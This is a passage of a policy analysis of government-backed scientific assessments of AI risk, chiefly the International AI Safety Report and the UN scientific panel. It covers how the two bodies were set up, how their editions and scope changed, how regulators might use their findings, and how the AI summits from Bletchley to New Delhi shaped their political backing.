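# State-nominated scientific assessments of AI risk and their use in regulation: from the Bletchley summit to the UN panel

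## What a state-nominated assessment is and how a regulator could use one

A scientific assessment is a report that evaluates and summarises existing research for decision-makers without running new experiments. It is state-nominated when governments put forward some of its members or advisers, whether or not those people take instructions from governments. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists review the literature on climate change, and representatives of 195 states approve its summaries line by line (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, 2024). Since November 2023, governments have backed two bodies that do similar work on artificial intelligence.

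Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report ("the Report"), a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The latest full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026, after an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations had commented on the draft.

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN panel") in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (UN, 2026) and plans to release its first comprehensive report in 2027.

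Both bodies respond to the same difficulty, which is that general-purpose AI (AI that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and analysing images) changes faster than researchers can study its effects. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, because a government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may act too late. Neither body tells governments what to do about it. The Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the UN panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. This stance is usually called policy-neutral, meaning that an assessment describes evidence relevant to policy without recommending a policy, so someone else has to turn the findings into law.

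### Four documents about one risk

AI can help people carry out cyberattacks. Four kinds of document deal with that risk in different ways, and comparing them shows how far a finding is from being a law.

A scientific assessment sets out what researchers know. For example, Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. They cite a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. They also cite a developer's statement from November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. Other results suggest limits. One system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest but solved nothing in a professional one. Attacks have become more frequent, but better detection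 could explain part of the rise, so Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Their evidence dates from before December 2025.

A risk assessment estimates how likely a particular harm to particular people is and how severe it would be. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers of the most capable models can sign, includes such assessments. For each large-scale risk, signatories write scenarios of how the harm might come about and then estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a label such as "critical", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high impact", or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. For cyberattacks, a company would have to estimate how likely its new model is to help someone disable a hospital network, for example, and how badly patients would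 be harmed. Bengio and colleagues rate how far AI contributed to recent trends in several types of attack, but they do not estimate the probability or cost of future attacks. Their work could still inform a company's estimate, since the code lists literature reviews among the ways to gather information beforehand.

A technical standard specifies how to test for a risk or manage it. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was intended to help create a global standard of baseline security requirements at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* identifies the resulting specification as ETSI TS 104 223. These documents cover attacks on AI systems, such as the poisoning of training data, which the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* explicitly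 distinguishes from cyber risks that stem from AI. A company could therefore meet all the requirements and still sell a model that is very good at writing malware. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* addresses that risk more directly, with guidance from an industry consortium on thresholds, capability tests and safeguards for AI misuse in cyberattacks. Companies that follow a European harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the law it supports, but this industry guidance carries no such presumption.

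A regulation specifies who must do what. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models physically and digitally secure. The EU's code of practice adds detail by listing four risks that every signatory has to examine. One is "cyber offence", which the code defines to include any significant lowering of the barriers that attackers face. Signing is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes, and adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

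Moving from one of these documents to another requires judgements that the science does not contain. No amount of evidence about AI-written malware can settle how much of that risk a society should tolerate. A scientific assessment can inform that decision, but under the EU code the companies themselves define the tiers of risk, decide which are acceptable, and justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

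### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Good science does not guarantee that anyone will use an assessment. In 2003 Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argued that science is more likely to influence action when the people who organise it raise three qualities together. The fullest definitions are those that Cash, Clark and colleagues gave in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), the working paper behind the article:

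- Credibility: the audience judges the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- Salience: the information bears on a decision that the audience actually faces, and it arrives in time.
- Legitimacy: the audience regards the process as unbiased and fair, including in the choice of who took part.

The early IPCC had high credibility but too little legitimacy. Its founders gave priority to credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, and participants from developing countries then began to ask why it included so few of their scientists and perspectives. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience. Its intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it.

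Cash and colleagues also claim that an assessment must meet a threshold for each quality. One that falls far short on legitimacy, for example, can fail however credible and relevant it is. They add that efforts to raise one quality often lower another. Involving officials in the drafting helps scientists ask useful questions, but it can also make the science look politically influenced. Pouget and colleagues find the same tension in AI, where it is probably worse. Wide participation helps to win political support, but the IPCC's process takes five to seven years, and much of the newest data on advanced AI is held inside companies or published without peer review. They concluded, before the UN panel existed, that no single institution could satisfy all these demands.

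The framework deserves some caution, partly because its evidence comes from case studies of water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, none of which moves as fast as AI. Cash and colleagues do not say where the thresholds lie, so the framework is better at explaining a failure afterwards than at predicting one. Different audiences may also judge the three qualities differently. A ministry that helped choose the advisers may find a report legitimate while a company or a government that had no part in choosing them does not.

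### Four ways a report can inform regulation

Putting a risk on the agenda takes the least authority. When the UN panel's preliminary report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait, arguing that governments and people lose their say in the outcome as AI advances without shared rules (UN, 2026). He presented this political conclusion as the lesson he drew. A few days later, the panel presented its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). None of this creates a legal duty. A campaign group's report could also put a risk on the agenda if ministers paid attention to it, and state nomination helps here mainly by getting their attention.

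A government can also use a report as evidence that a law addresses a real problem and is proportionate. For a law on AI-assisted hacking, the finding that criminals already use AI would support the law, while the open question about overall severity would help its opponents. The report needs more authority for this use, because opponents will search it for weaknesses. Cash and colleagues observe that people who dislike an assessment's implications play up its uncertainties. Still, a law gets its binding force from the legislature, and the report is only one piece of evidence among several.

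A report must meet a much higher standard when a regulator uses it to interpret an open-ended legal term. Under the EU code, signatories must run model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the code's glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". That definition does not name a particular test, so an official who doubts a company's cyber evaluation needs some outside account of what the forefront is. Bengio and colleagues point out in the Report that results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code an attacker cannot see, and that most evaluations test isolated skills rather than a whole attack. An official could argue from this that a company had fallen short if it ran only source-code tests. The company could reply that a weakness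 in common tests does not prove that better ones were available when it ran its own. The official would need to answer this before finding the company non-compliant, and a general summary of the research may not be enough to do so.

Naming a report in a rule can require the report to have more authority than any other use does, depending on what the rule requires companies to do with it. The EU code contains two mild versions. When signatories list possible risks, they take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's own Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for the purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. When they describe their security measures, they state how far these align with international standards or other relevant guidance, such as a report on securing model weights by RAND, a US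 research organisation. The RAND report needed no government nominations to be cited, so a rule can evidently point to a useful document without them. A stronger version would oblige companies to mitigate every risk in the newest edition of a report. The people writing the report could then change companies' duties by revising a chapter, without any vote in a legislature, so it would matter a great deal who had chosen them and who could overrule them.

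### The argument and what each use needs

These considerations suggest a conditional argument. A report can serve as a reference for regulators if four premises hold:

1. Acceptance: those affected accept how its authors made it.
2. Soundness: its findings are sound and current.
3. Translation: regulators can turn the findings into duties.
4. Added value: it adds something that government testing and standards bodies do not supply.

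Acceptance is the same as what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy. Soundness is close to their credibility but stricter, because credibility concerns what an audience believes, while a regulator who has to defend a decision in court needs the finding to be right. Soundness also includes being up to date, which they count under salience, because an old finding about what AI systems cannot do may have become false. Translation is the part of salience that concerns a regulator. Added value has no counterpart in their scheme, but it is included here because regulators have alternatives. An AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, can examine a particular model directly, and a standards body can write the test procedure.

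The four uses lean on these premises to different degrees.

| Use | Authority required | Acceptance | Soundness | Translation | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a risk on the agenda | Low | By the governments it addresses | In outline | Not needed | Not needed |
| Evidence for a law's justification | Moderate | Enough to withstand opponents | Needed when the law passes | Not needed | Helpful |
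| Content for an open legal term | High | Needed, including from companies | Needed for the date of the conduct at issue | Needed | Needed |
| Named in a rule, with binding effect | Highest | Needed | Needed in every later edition | Needed | Needed |

The entries for added value are the most open to dispute. A report that repeats what a government laboratory has already found is still useful to a legislature, since agreement between independent sources strengthens the case for a law. But if a recognised standard already specifies how to test a model's hacking ability, a regulator interpreting "state of the art" will use the standard and treat a summary of the literature as background reading. RAND's place in the EU code also suggests that the row on naming is too demanding for rules that mention a document merely as an example. For such rules, a sound and practical text may be enough, and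 acceptance may matter much less.

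## How the International AI Safety Report was set up and how its editions changed

### Proposals for a climate panel for AI

In the months before the Bletchley summit, several groups proposed an international body that would do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate change. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contained one of the more detailed plans, for a Commission on Frontier AI that would convene experts to assess questions such as the dangerous uses of advanced systems and the effects of regulation on innovation. Bengio was a co-author, along with staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper argued that experts disagreed widely about AI's risks, that the disagreement could get worse as the effects of AI grew, and that governments might need to act together before some of the harms appeared.

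Ho and colleagues also explained why such a commission might fail. The IPCC's most recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Research on advanced AI was thin by comparison, so experts nominated by states would have no robust science to protect them from political interests. Broad political representation would help the commission's legitimacy, but they doubted that a commission with such representation could build consensus effectively. They thought the speed of AI development might call for advisory panels that were "less institutionalized and politically authoritative".

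Two weeks before the summit, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). They wanted computer scientists to run the panel, without diplomats or political appointees. It would do no research of its own and make no policy proposals, which they thought would keep it free of conflicts of interest. They also hoped that AI companies would come to treat it as a trusted body to report to.

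On 27 October, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a longer list of design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The panel would deal only with safety and security, protect companies' intellectual property so that they would share information, and help develop international benchmarks. It would have no regulatory authority, and it would need stable funding to be independent. The proposal did not specify where the money would come from. Some of its authors, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, led companies whose products the panel would have assessed, which is a reason for some caution about their wish to give it no regulatory authority.

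### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The Report's political basis was the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, in which governments committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues quote the Declaration's claim that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", which covered misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. The governments also recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The Report's editions have varied in how much they cover these broader effects.

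The summit's British chair set out the plan for the Report in a statement a day later. According to the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the 29 countries represented, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI. The Report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further work, without producing new material. It would inform policy but make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

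According to the statement, the UK, as host, had commissioned the Report from Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. A group of leading academics would support him, and an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the summit countries and other partner countries would advise him. The UK would set up the secretariat. The only deadline was to publish the Report before the next summit.

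Later descriptions of the Report's origin differ in emphasis. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes the series as mandated by the nations at the summit. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release by the Office of the Chair, credits the UK government with commissioning it. Both are accurate, since thirty governments and organisations supported the Report and the UK government chose the Chair and provided the staff. This arrangement supports the argument's first premise, acceptance of the Report, but less than the number of supporting countries might suggest.

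The Bletchley plan kept the October proposals' narrow scope, reliance on existing research and ban on policy advice. It left out a permanent organisation, independent funding, new benchmarks and any arrangement for companies to hand over information. This made it closer to the lighter panel that Ho and colleagues had thought might suit a fast-moving field, although the statement does not show that their paper was the reason.

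The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, criticised the plan from the start. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* accused the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, of reviving a bad idea. It presumed that the new body would summarise policy options as well as risks, and it described the supporters as "like-minded governments". The chair's statement ruled out recommendations, and governments that include those of China, Saudi Arabia and the United States are hard to call like-minded. The institute's complaint that IPCC summaries are only "supposedly authoritative" is harder to dismiss, because a summary can gain more authority than the underlying research justifies, even if it makes no recommendations.

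### The objectives and principles of February 2024

Three months after the summit, the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out rules for the work. The objective was a shared, up-to-date understanding of the safety of advanced AI, based on syntheses of the scientific literature. The process was to be open, subject to government confidentiality, and to include experts with a range of views. Reports had to be transparent about their sources and contributors' interests, and remain neutral on policy. The Chair had the final say over the text.

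The International AI Safety Report could cite sources that had not been peer-reviewed, as long as they were of high quality. The stated reason was that the field moves quickly. Without this rule the Report would have been out of date on publication, but the rule meant that its writers, rather than journals, had to check the quality of those sources.

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists six signs of a good source. Such a source makes an original contribution, engages thoroughly with earlier work, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods, highlights their limitations, and has been influential among scientists. The last sign fits badly with a rule meant to let in new work, since a paper that is a few weeks old has had little time to influence anyone. The list also does not specify how many signs a source must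 show. The asterisks in the bibliography are a more useful safeguard. They mark anything that an AI company published, as well as preprints with at least half their authors at such companies, so readers can see when the account of a model rests on its developer's own report.

Another rule required the report to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The interim edition reported, for example, that some experts considered a slowdown in AI progress by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel could also put differing views on record, but only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. He thought the tone was excessively negative and could leave policymakers with the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments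 a significant omission, and asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education and democratic processes.

The government wrote the detailed 2024 procedures only for the two versions of the first report, and they were to be reviewed and updated before any further reports. The February 2026 edition was the first they did not cover. It remains neutral on policy, and it describes the roles of the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel in almost the same words as in 2024. However, the 2024 procedures drew the nominees from the Bletchley nations and the UN, while the newer list also includes New Zealand and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Representatives of industry and civil society now review the consolidated draft alongside the nominees, a stage that the 2024 procedures did not contain. The edition's own account is therefore a better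 starting point for understanding how it was produced than the 2024 text, which is out of date on who nominates and who comments.

### How the editions compare

The series began as the "State of the Science" report in November 2023, became the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in May 2024, and was then renamed the International AI Safety Report. The contributor figures in the table come from Bengio for the interim edition, the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) for the first full edition, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl for the February 2026 edition. The list of nominating bodies for January 2025 comes from *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

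| Edition | Scope | Experts | Nominating bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | General-purpose AI, with a broad list of risks | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full edition, January 2025 | General-purpose AI, still including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Key updates, October and November 2025 | Developments since January, in two short reports | Over 100 for the series as a whole | Over 30 countries and organisations |
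| Second full edition, February 2026 | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

Mila counts 96 experts for the January 2025 edition, while the British government counts 100. Nominees are a minority of the experts, although the British announcement reads as though governments had nominated all of them. For the 2026 edition, each nominating body put forward one person, which makes 32 nominees out of more than 100 experts. Just over 30 people wrote the text, and 24 senior advisers and many outside reviewers commented on it. The number of nominating countries fell by one because the United States, which had a nominee in 2024, is missing from the 2026 list.

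Governments have nominated both officials and researchers. In May 2024 the UK put forward its chief scientific adviser and the United Arab Emirates an official from the prime minister's office, while Spain and Brazil chose researchers. A country's nominee can also change between editions. Australia's nominee in 2024 was Bronwyn Fox of the national research agency CSIRO. For the latest edition, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Liming Zhu, also of CSIRO, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026).

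#### From frontier AI to general-purpose AI

The governments at Bletchley had asked for a report on frontier AI, which the summit defined as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. By February 2024 the official term was "advanced AI", and the interim edition of May 2024 covered only general-purpose AI. Bengio's explanation was partly practical. He and his co-authors had about six months, so they concentrated on the kind of AI that was progressing fastest and whose risks researchers had studied least. They left out most risks from "narrow" systems built for a single task, such as software that screens job applicants, as well as military uses such as autonomous weapons.

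The change of term from "frontier AI" to "general-purpose AI" had a limited effect on scope. Within general-purpose AI, the interim edition concentrated on systems at least as capable as the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, which is close to the Bletchley definition of the frontier. The new definition also included models that can do many tasks within one scientific field, such as structural biology, and specialised systems that developers derive from a general-purpose model. It has a practical advantage for regulators, because whether a model can do many different tasks does not depend on what competitors release later. A model can drop out of the frontier category when a better one appears, even though it is as capable of causing harm as before.

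#### More reviewers and faster updates

For the interim edition, Bengio excluded input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, and took advice from very few civil society organisations. The exclusion did not apply to governments' nominees, and Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony. Bengio also saw a drawback to the exclusion, since companies had driven most of the recent progress and had published research on risk that the Report cites. He therefore invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the full edition.

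By February 2026 outside review had become much wider. Bengio and colleagues list about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies among the reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Including companies gives the writing team access to people with inside knowledge of the most advanced systems, and gives the companies less reason to complain that nobody consulted them. It also lets them try to influence a text about their own products. The writing team does not have to accept any comment, so the list of reviewers alone does not show how much influence the companies had.

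The second change was to publish more often. Nine months after the January 2025 edition, the team published the first of two "key updates", shorter reports on selected developments. According to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the team considered a single annual report too slow for the field. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes the team as writing that AI was "advancing far too fast" for that. The October update covered advances in capabilities and their implications for risk. The second update, published in November as part of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) series, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

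The updates show that the original format could not keep pace, and they are probably a sensible response. They give regulators newer findings, but regulators have to read three documents together and work out which parts of the January text the later ones replace. A law that named "the International AI Safety Report" would also have to specify whether it included the updates.

#### The move to "emerging risks"

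The February 2026 edition has a narrower scope than its predecessor. It runs to 220 pages according to Transformer, with about 156 pages before the references, compared with about 90 in the interim edition. It covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The word "frontier" thus returned to the Report, but it now limits which risks are covered instead of which systems. Bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright are no longer in scope. The new table of contents also lacks the interim edition's separate sections on market concentration and the global AI divide. The remaining subjects include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, manipulation, labour markets and human autonomy.

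In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for narrowing the Report's focus: careful analysis is more useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is especially high, and a narrower Report complements other assessments, including the UN panel's. He says the decision followed extensive consultation. Both reasons are plausible, and the emphasis fits the Bletchley Declaration's passage on frontier risks.

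Still, the new boundary reflects priorities as well as evidence. In his note to the interim edition, Bengio said that the next report would discuss AI's impact on the environment in greater detail, and he hoped it would say more about the global AI divide. Within two years the environment was out of scope. The edition also keeps some risks that do not depend on the most advanced systems. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article in The Standard, relays the Report's finding that many tools for making fake sexual images are free or cheap and require little technical expertise. It is hard to see why such images count as an emerging risk while biased decisions or leaks of private data do not, unless the Report's writers also considered which subjects other bodies would cover.

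Under a rule tied to the newest edition, companies would have lost their duties on bias, privacy and copyright in February 2026, even if the evidence for those harms had not weakened. A regulator could avoid this by naming a particular edition, but would then be relying on increasingly old findings.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report also describes future scenarios more specifically than earlier editions, using new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. It says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically. Officials can plan for each of these cases more easily than if they were told only that experts disagree.

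### A secretariat without a permanent home

The Report still has no institution of its own. At Bletchley the UK, as the summit's host, agreed to set up the secretariat, and it later agreed to provide it until a long-term international home was found. Under the February 2024 document, the secretariat was to explore options for reports beyond 2024, aiming to announce a plan before the second version of the first report.

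More than two years after Bletchley, the temporary arrangement was still in place. According to the February 2026 launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, which gives the Report operational support. The main change is that a larger share of the secretariat now comes from Mila, in Montreal. Mila had one member in May 2024, while in 2026 Bengio and colleagues list five, alongside nine from the British institute. The series also now has its own website, and the British government has withdrawn the page where it published the January 2025 edition. But the Crown holds the copyright of the 2026 edition, and enquiries go to an address at the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

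The secretariat is British, but Bengio wrote in 2024 that it had been important to him that the UK government agreed to the scientists' complete independence, and the 2026 edition states that the writing team had full discretion over the content. The greater weakness is that the arrangement may not last. Suleyman and colleagues had wanted a stable funding base because an assessment body that depends on one sponsor may have to worry about what the sponsor thinks. Neither the chair's statement of 2023 nor the principles of 2024 set a budget, a funding period or a contribution from any other government. Mila's announcement credits the British department with supporting the January 2025 edition. If the department ended its support, neither founding document would oblige another government to take over.

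The publication schedule is just as loose. Editions have followed the summit calendar, with the interim version published in May 2024 for Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 for Paris and the second in February 2026 for India. The first full edition was due in the last quarter of 2024, so it came out about a month late. As of October 2026, the February edition is the latest full one. The founding documents provided for two versions of a first report and did not commit any government to a third edition, so a regulator who drafts a rule around future editions would be relying on political goodwill.

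## How the summits after Bletchley affected the Report's political backing

The Report depends on political goodwill, which is best judged by what governments do. They can commit in a summit's final document to using the Report, and they can nominate someone to the Expert Advisory Panel. By February 2026, governments had stopped mentioning the Report in their summit declaration, but every country on the panel in 2025 except the United States was still on it.

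### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea opened the second summit on 21 May 2024 with a leaders' meeting by video. Bletchley had dealt almost entirely with safety, and the Korean summit added innovation and inclusiveness, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*. Leaders representing the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) notes that 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day.

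The leaders committed to the Report in an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which stated that they intended to use assessments such as the Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". If several governments base their rules on the same account of the evidence, a regulator in one can defend a decision by citing facts that the others also accept. No later summit produced as strong a commitment to the Report.

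The commitment was still fairly weak, because it was a statement of intent and the words "where appropriate" let each government decide when the Report mattered. Only ten countries and the EU made it, including the United States, then under President Biden. China and India both had nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, but neither belonged to the leaders' group.

#### The network of AI safety institutes

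In the same annex, the leaders said they aimed to build an international network to speed up the science of AI safety. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describes this as an agreement to launch a network of safety institutes. South Korea did not yet have a safety institute, and President Yoon Suk-yeol promised to work towards one and to join the network, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*.

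The annex also lists what the governments might do together: share information about what models can do and what risks they pose, monitor harms and incidents, build evaluations and data sets, and promote international standards. Most of this work produces new evidence, so the network could fill some of the gaps that the Report identifies, and later editions could cite the network's results.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In late 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then, the British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and its American counterpart had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

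The network's new name suggests a narrower purpose, with more attention to testing methods and less to what governments should do about the results. But joint evaluations and compatible methods were part of the plan from the start, so the work may have changed less than the name. The EU's code of practice refers to the network by its old name, which shows a small practical problem with citing outside bodies in rules.

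### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it a much wider agenda, with separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work, and innovation and culture. India co-chaired it. The first full edition of the Report was presented there, according to the UK Government, which gave it a large audience, but the summit produced little written support for it.

The final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025), covers only civil uses of AI. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories prioritize the public interest and narrowing digital divides, partly through open AI models. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists avoiding market concentration, improving the future of work and making AI environmentally sustainable among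 the other priorities. The statement lists "safe" alongside "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but did not mention the Report or repeat the Seoul commitment to use it.

Signatory counts differ, probably because some governments joined late. ThePrint counted 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union when the statement came out, while HCAMag counted 64 signatories in all, including China. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

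The British and American governments gave different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British objection was partly that the text did too little about serious risks, which is compatible with supporting the Report, and the UK continued to provide the Report's secretariat. Whether a government signed in Paris is therefore poor evidence of whether it supported the Report.

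### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit to move attention from frontier risks to development. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with having "widened the lens" to include economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. The programme had seven pillars, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources.

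The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, does not use the word "safety" or mention the Report. The closest passage is on "secure and trusted AI", where the signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise industry-led voluntary measures and a voluntary platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice. The "Science" section covers the use of AI in research, but not the scientific study of AI's risks.

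The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the draft that the EU's member states received on 10 February, has the same passage on security as the final declaration and also does not mention the Report. Negotiators therefore did not remove a mention of the Report in the last days before the summit, though earlier drafts may have been different.

The number of signatories was the summit's main diplomatic success. The embassy's page lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. China, Russia, the UK and the United States all endorsed the declaration.

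The American endorsement of the declaration surprised some observers. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that the United States would apparently not join. The United States signed anyway, which suggests that the declaration required little of its signatories.

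The Report got more attention at the summit than in the declaration. Bengio discussed it in a session with Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the director of the UK AI Security Institute, Adam Beaumont, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Bengio had told Transformer beforehand that he did not expect treaties, but that such summits help countries coordinate informally.

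The edition also opens with forewords from two ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, calls the Report an essential tool for policymakers. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, recommends it to help shape national strategies and highlights practical measures, including "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises extra safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. Vaishnaw also promoted the declaration to the press, although it did not ask anyone to use the Report.

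### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States is missing from the 2026 contributor list in Bengio and colleagues, but it was still on the British government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* in its 4 July 2025 update. Its nominee was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. President Trump had been in office for over five months by then, so his return to power did not lead to an immediate, formal withdrawal.

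When the new edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. He said American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's questions about the decision. American officials may have objected to something in the text, or may have wanted fewer international commitments in general. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

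Being listed as a contributor commits a government to very little. Bengio and colleagues state that the Report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and that the panel gave only technical feedback. In 2024, Ireland's nominee put his disagreements on record, and Ireland stayed on the panel. A government that disliked some of the findings could therefore have stayed too, which makes a general reluctance to take part a somewhat more likely reason for leaving than a dispute about the science.

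American officials have explained their opposition to global governance more fully than their position on the Report. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, argued that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The meeting was part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34 other countries signed the meeting's joint statement on AI opportunity.

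In July, at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a White House adviser spoke about AI adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. By September, President Trump was calling for AI to be left "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this stance even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

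None of these statements is an argument against scientific assessment itself. The Report recommends no policies, so a government could reject global regulation and still want to know what AI systems can do. But an official who expects assessments to lead to regulation has a reason to avoid association with them. Either way, the effect on the Report's content was probably small, since American researchers helped write the 2026 edition and American companies reviewed it.

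The absence of US backing may have a larger effect on the Report's standing. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Many of the companies that a regulator might want to hold to the Report's findings are American, and they can now point out that their government did not back it. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel were also supposed to promote the findings in their countries, and no American nominee is left to do that.

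### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

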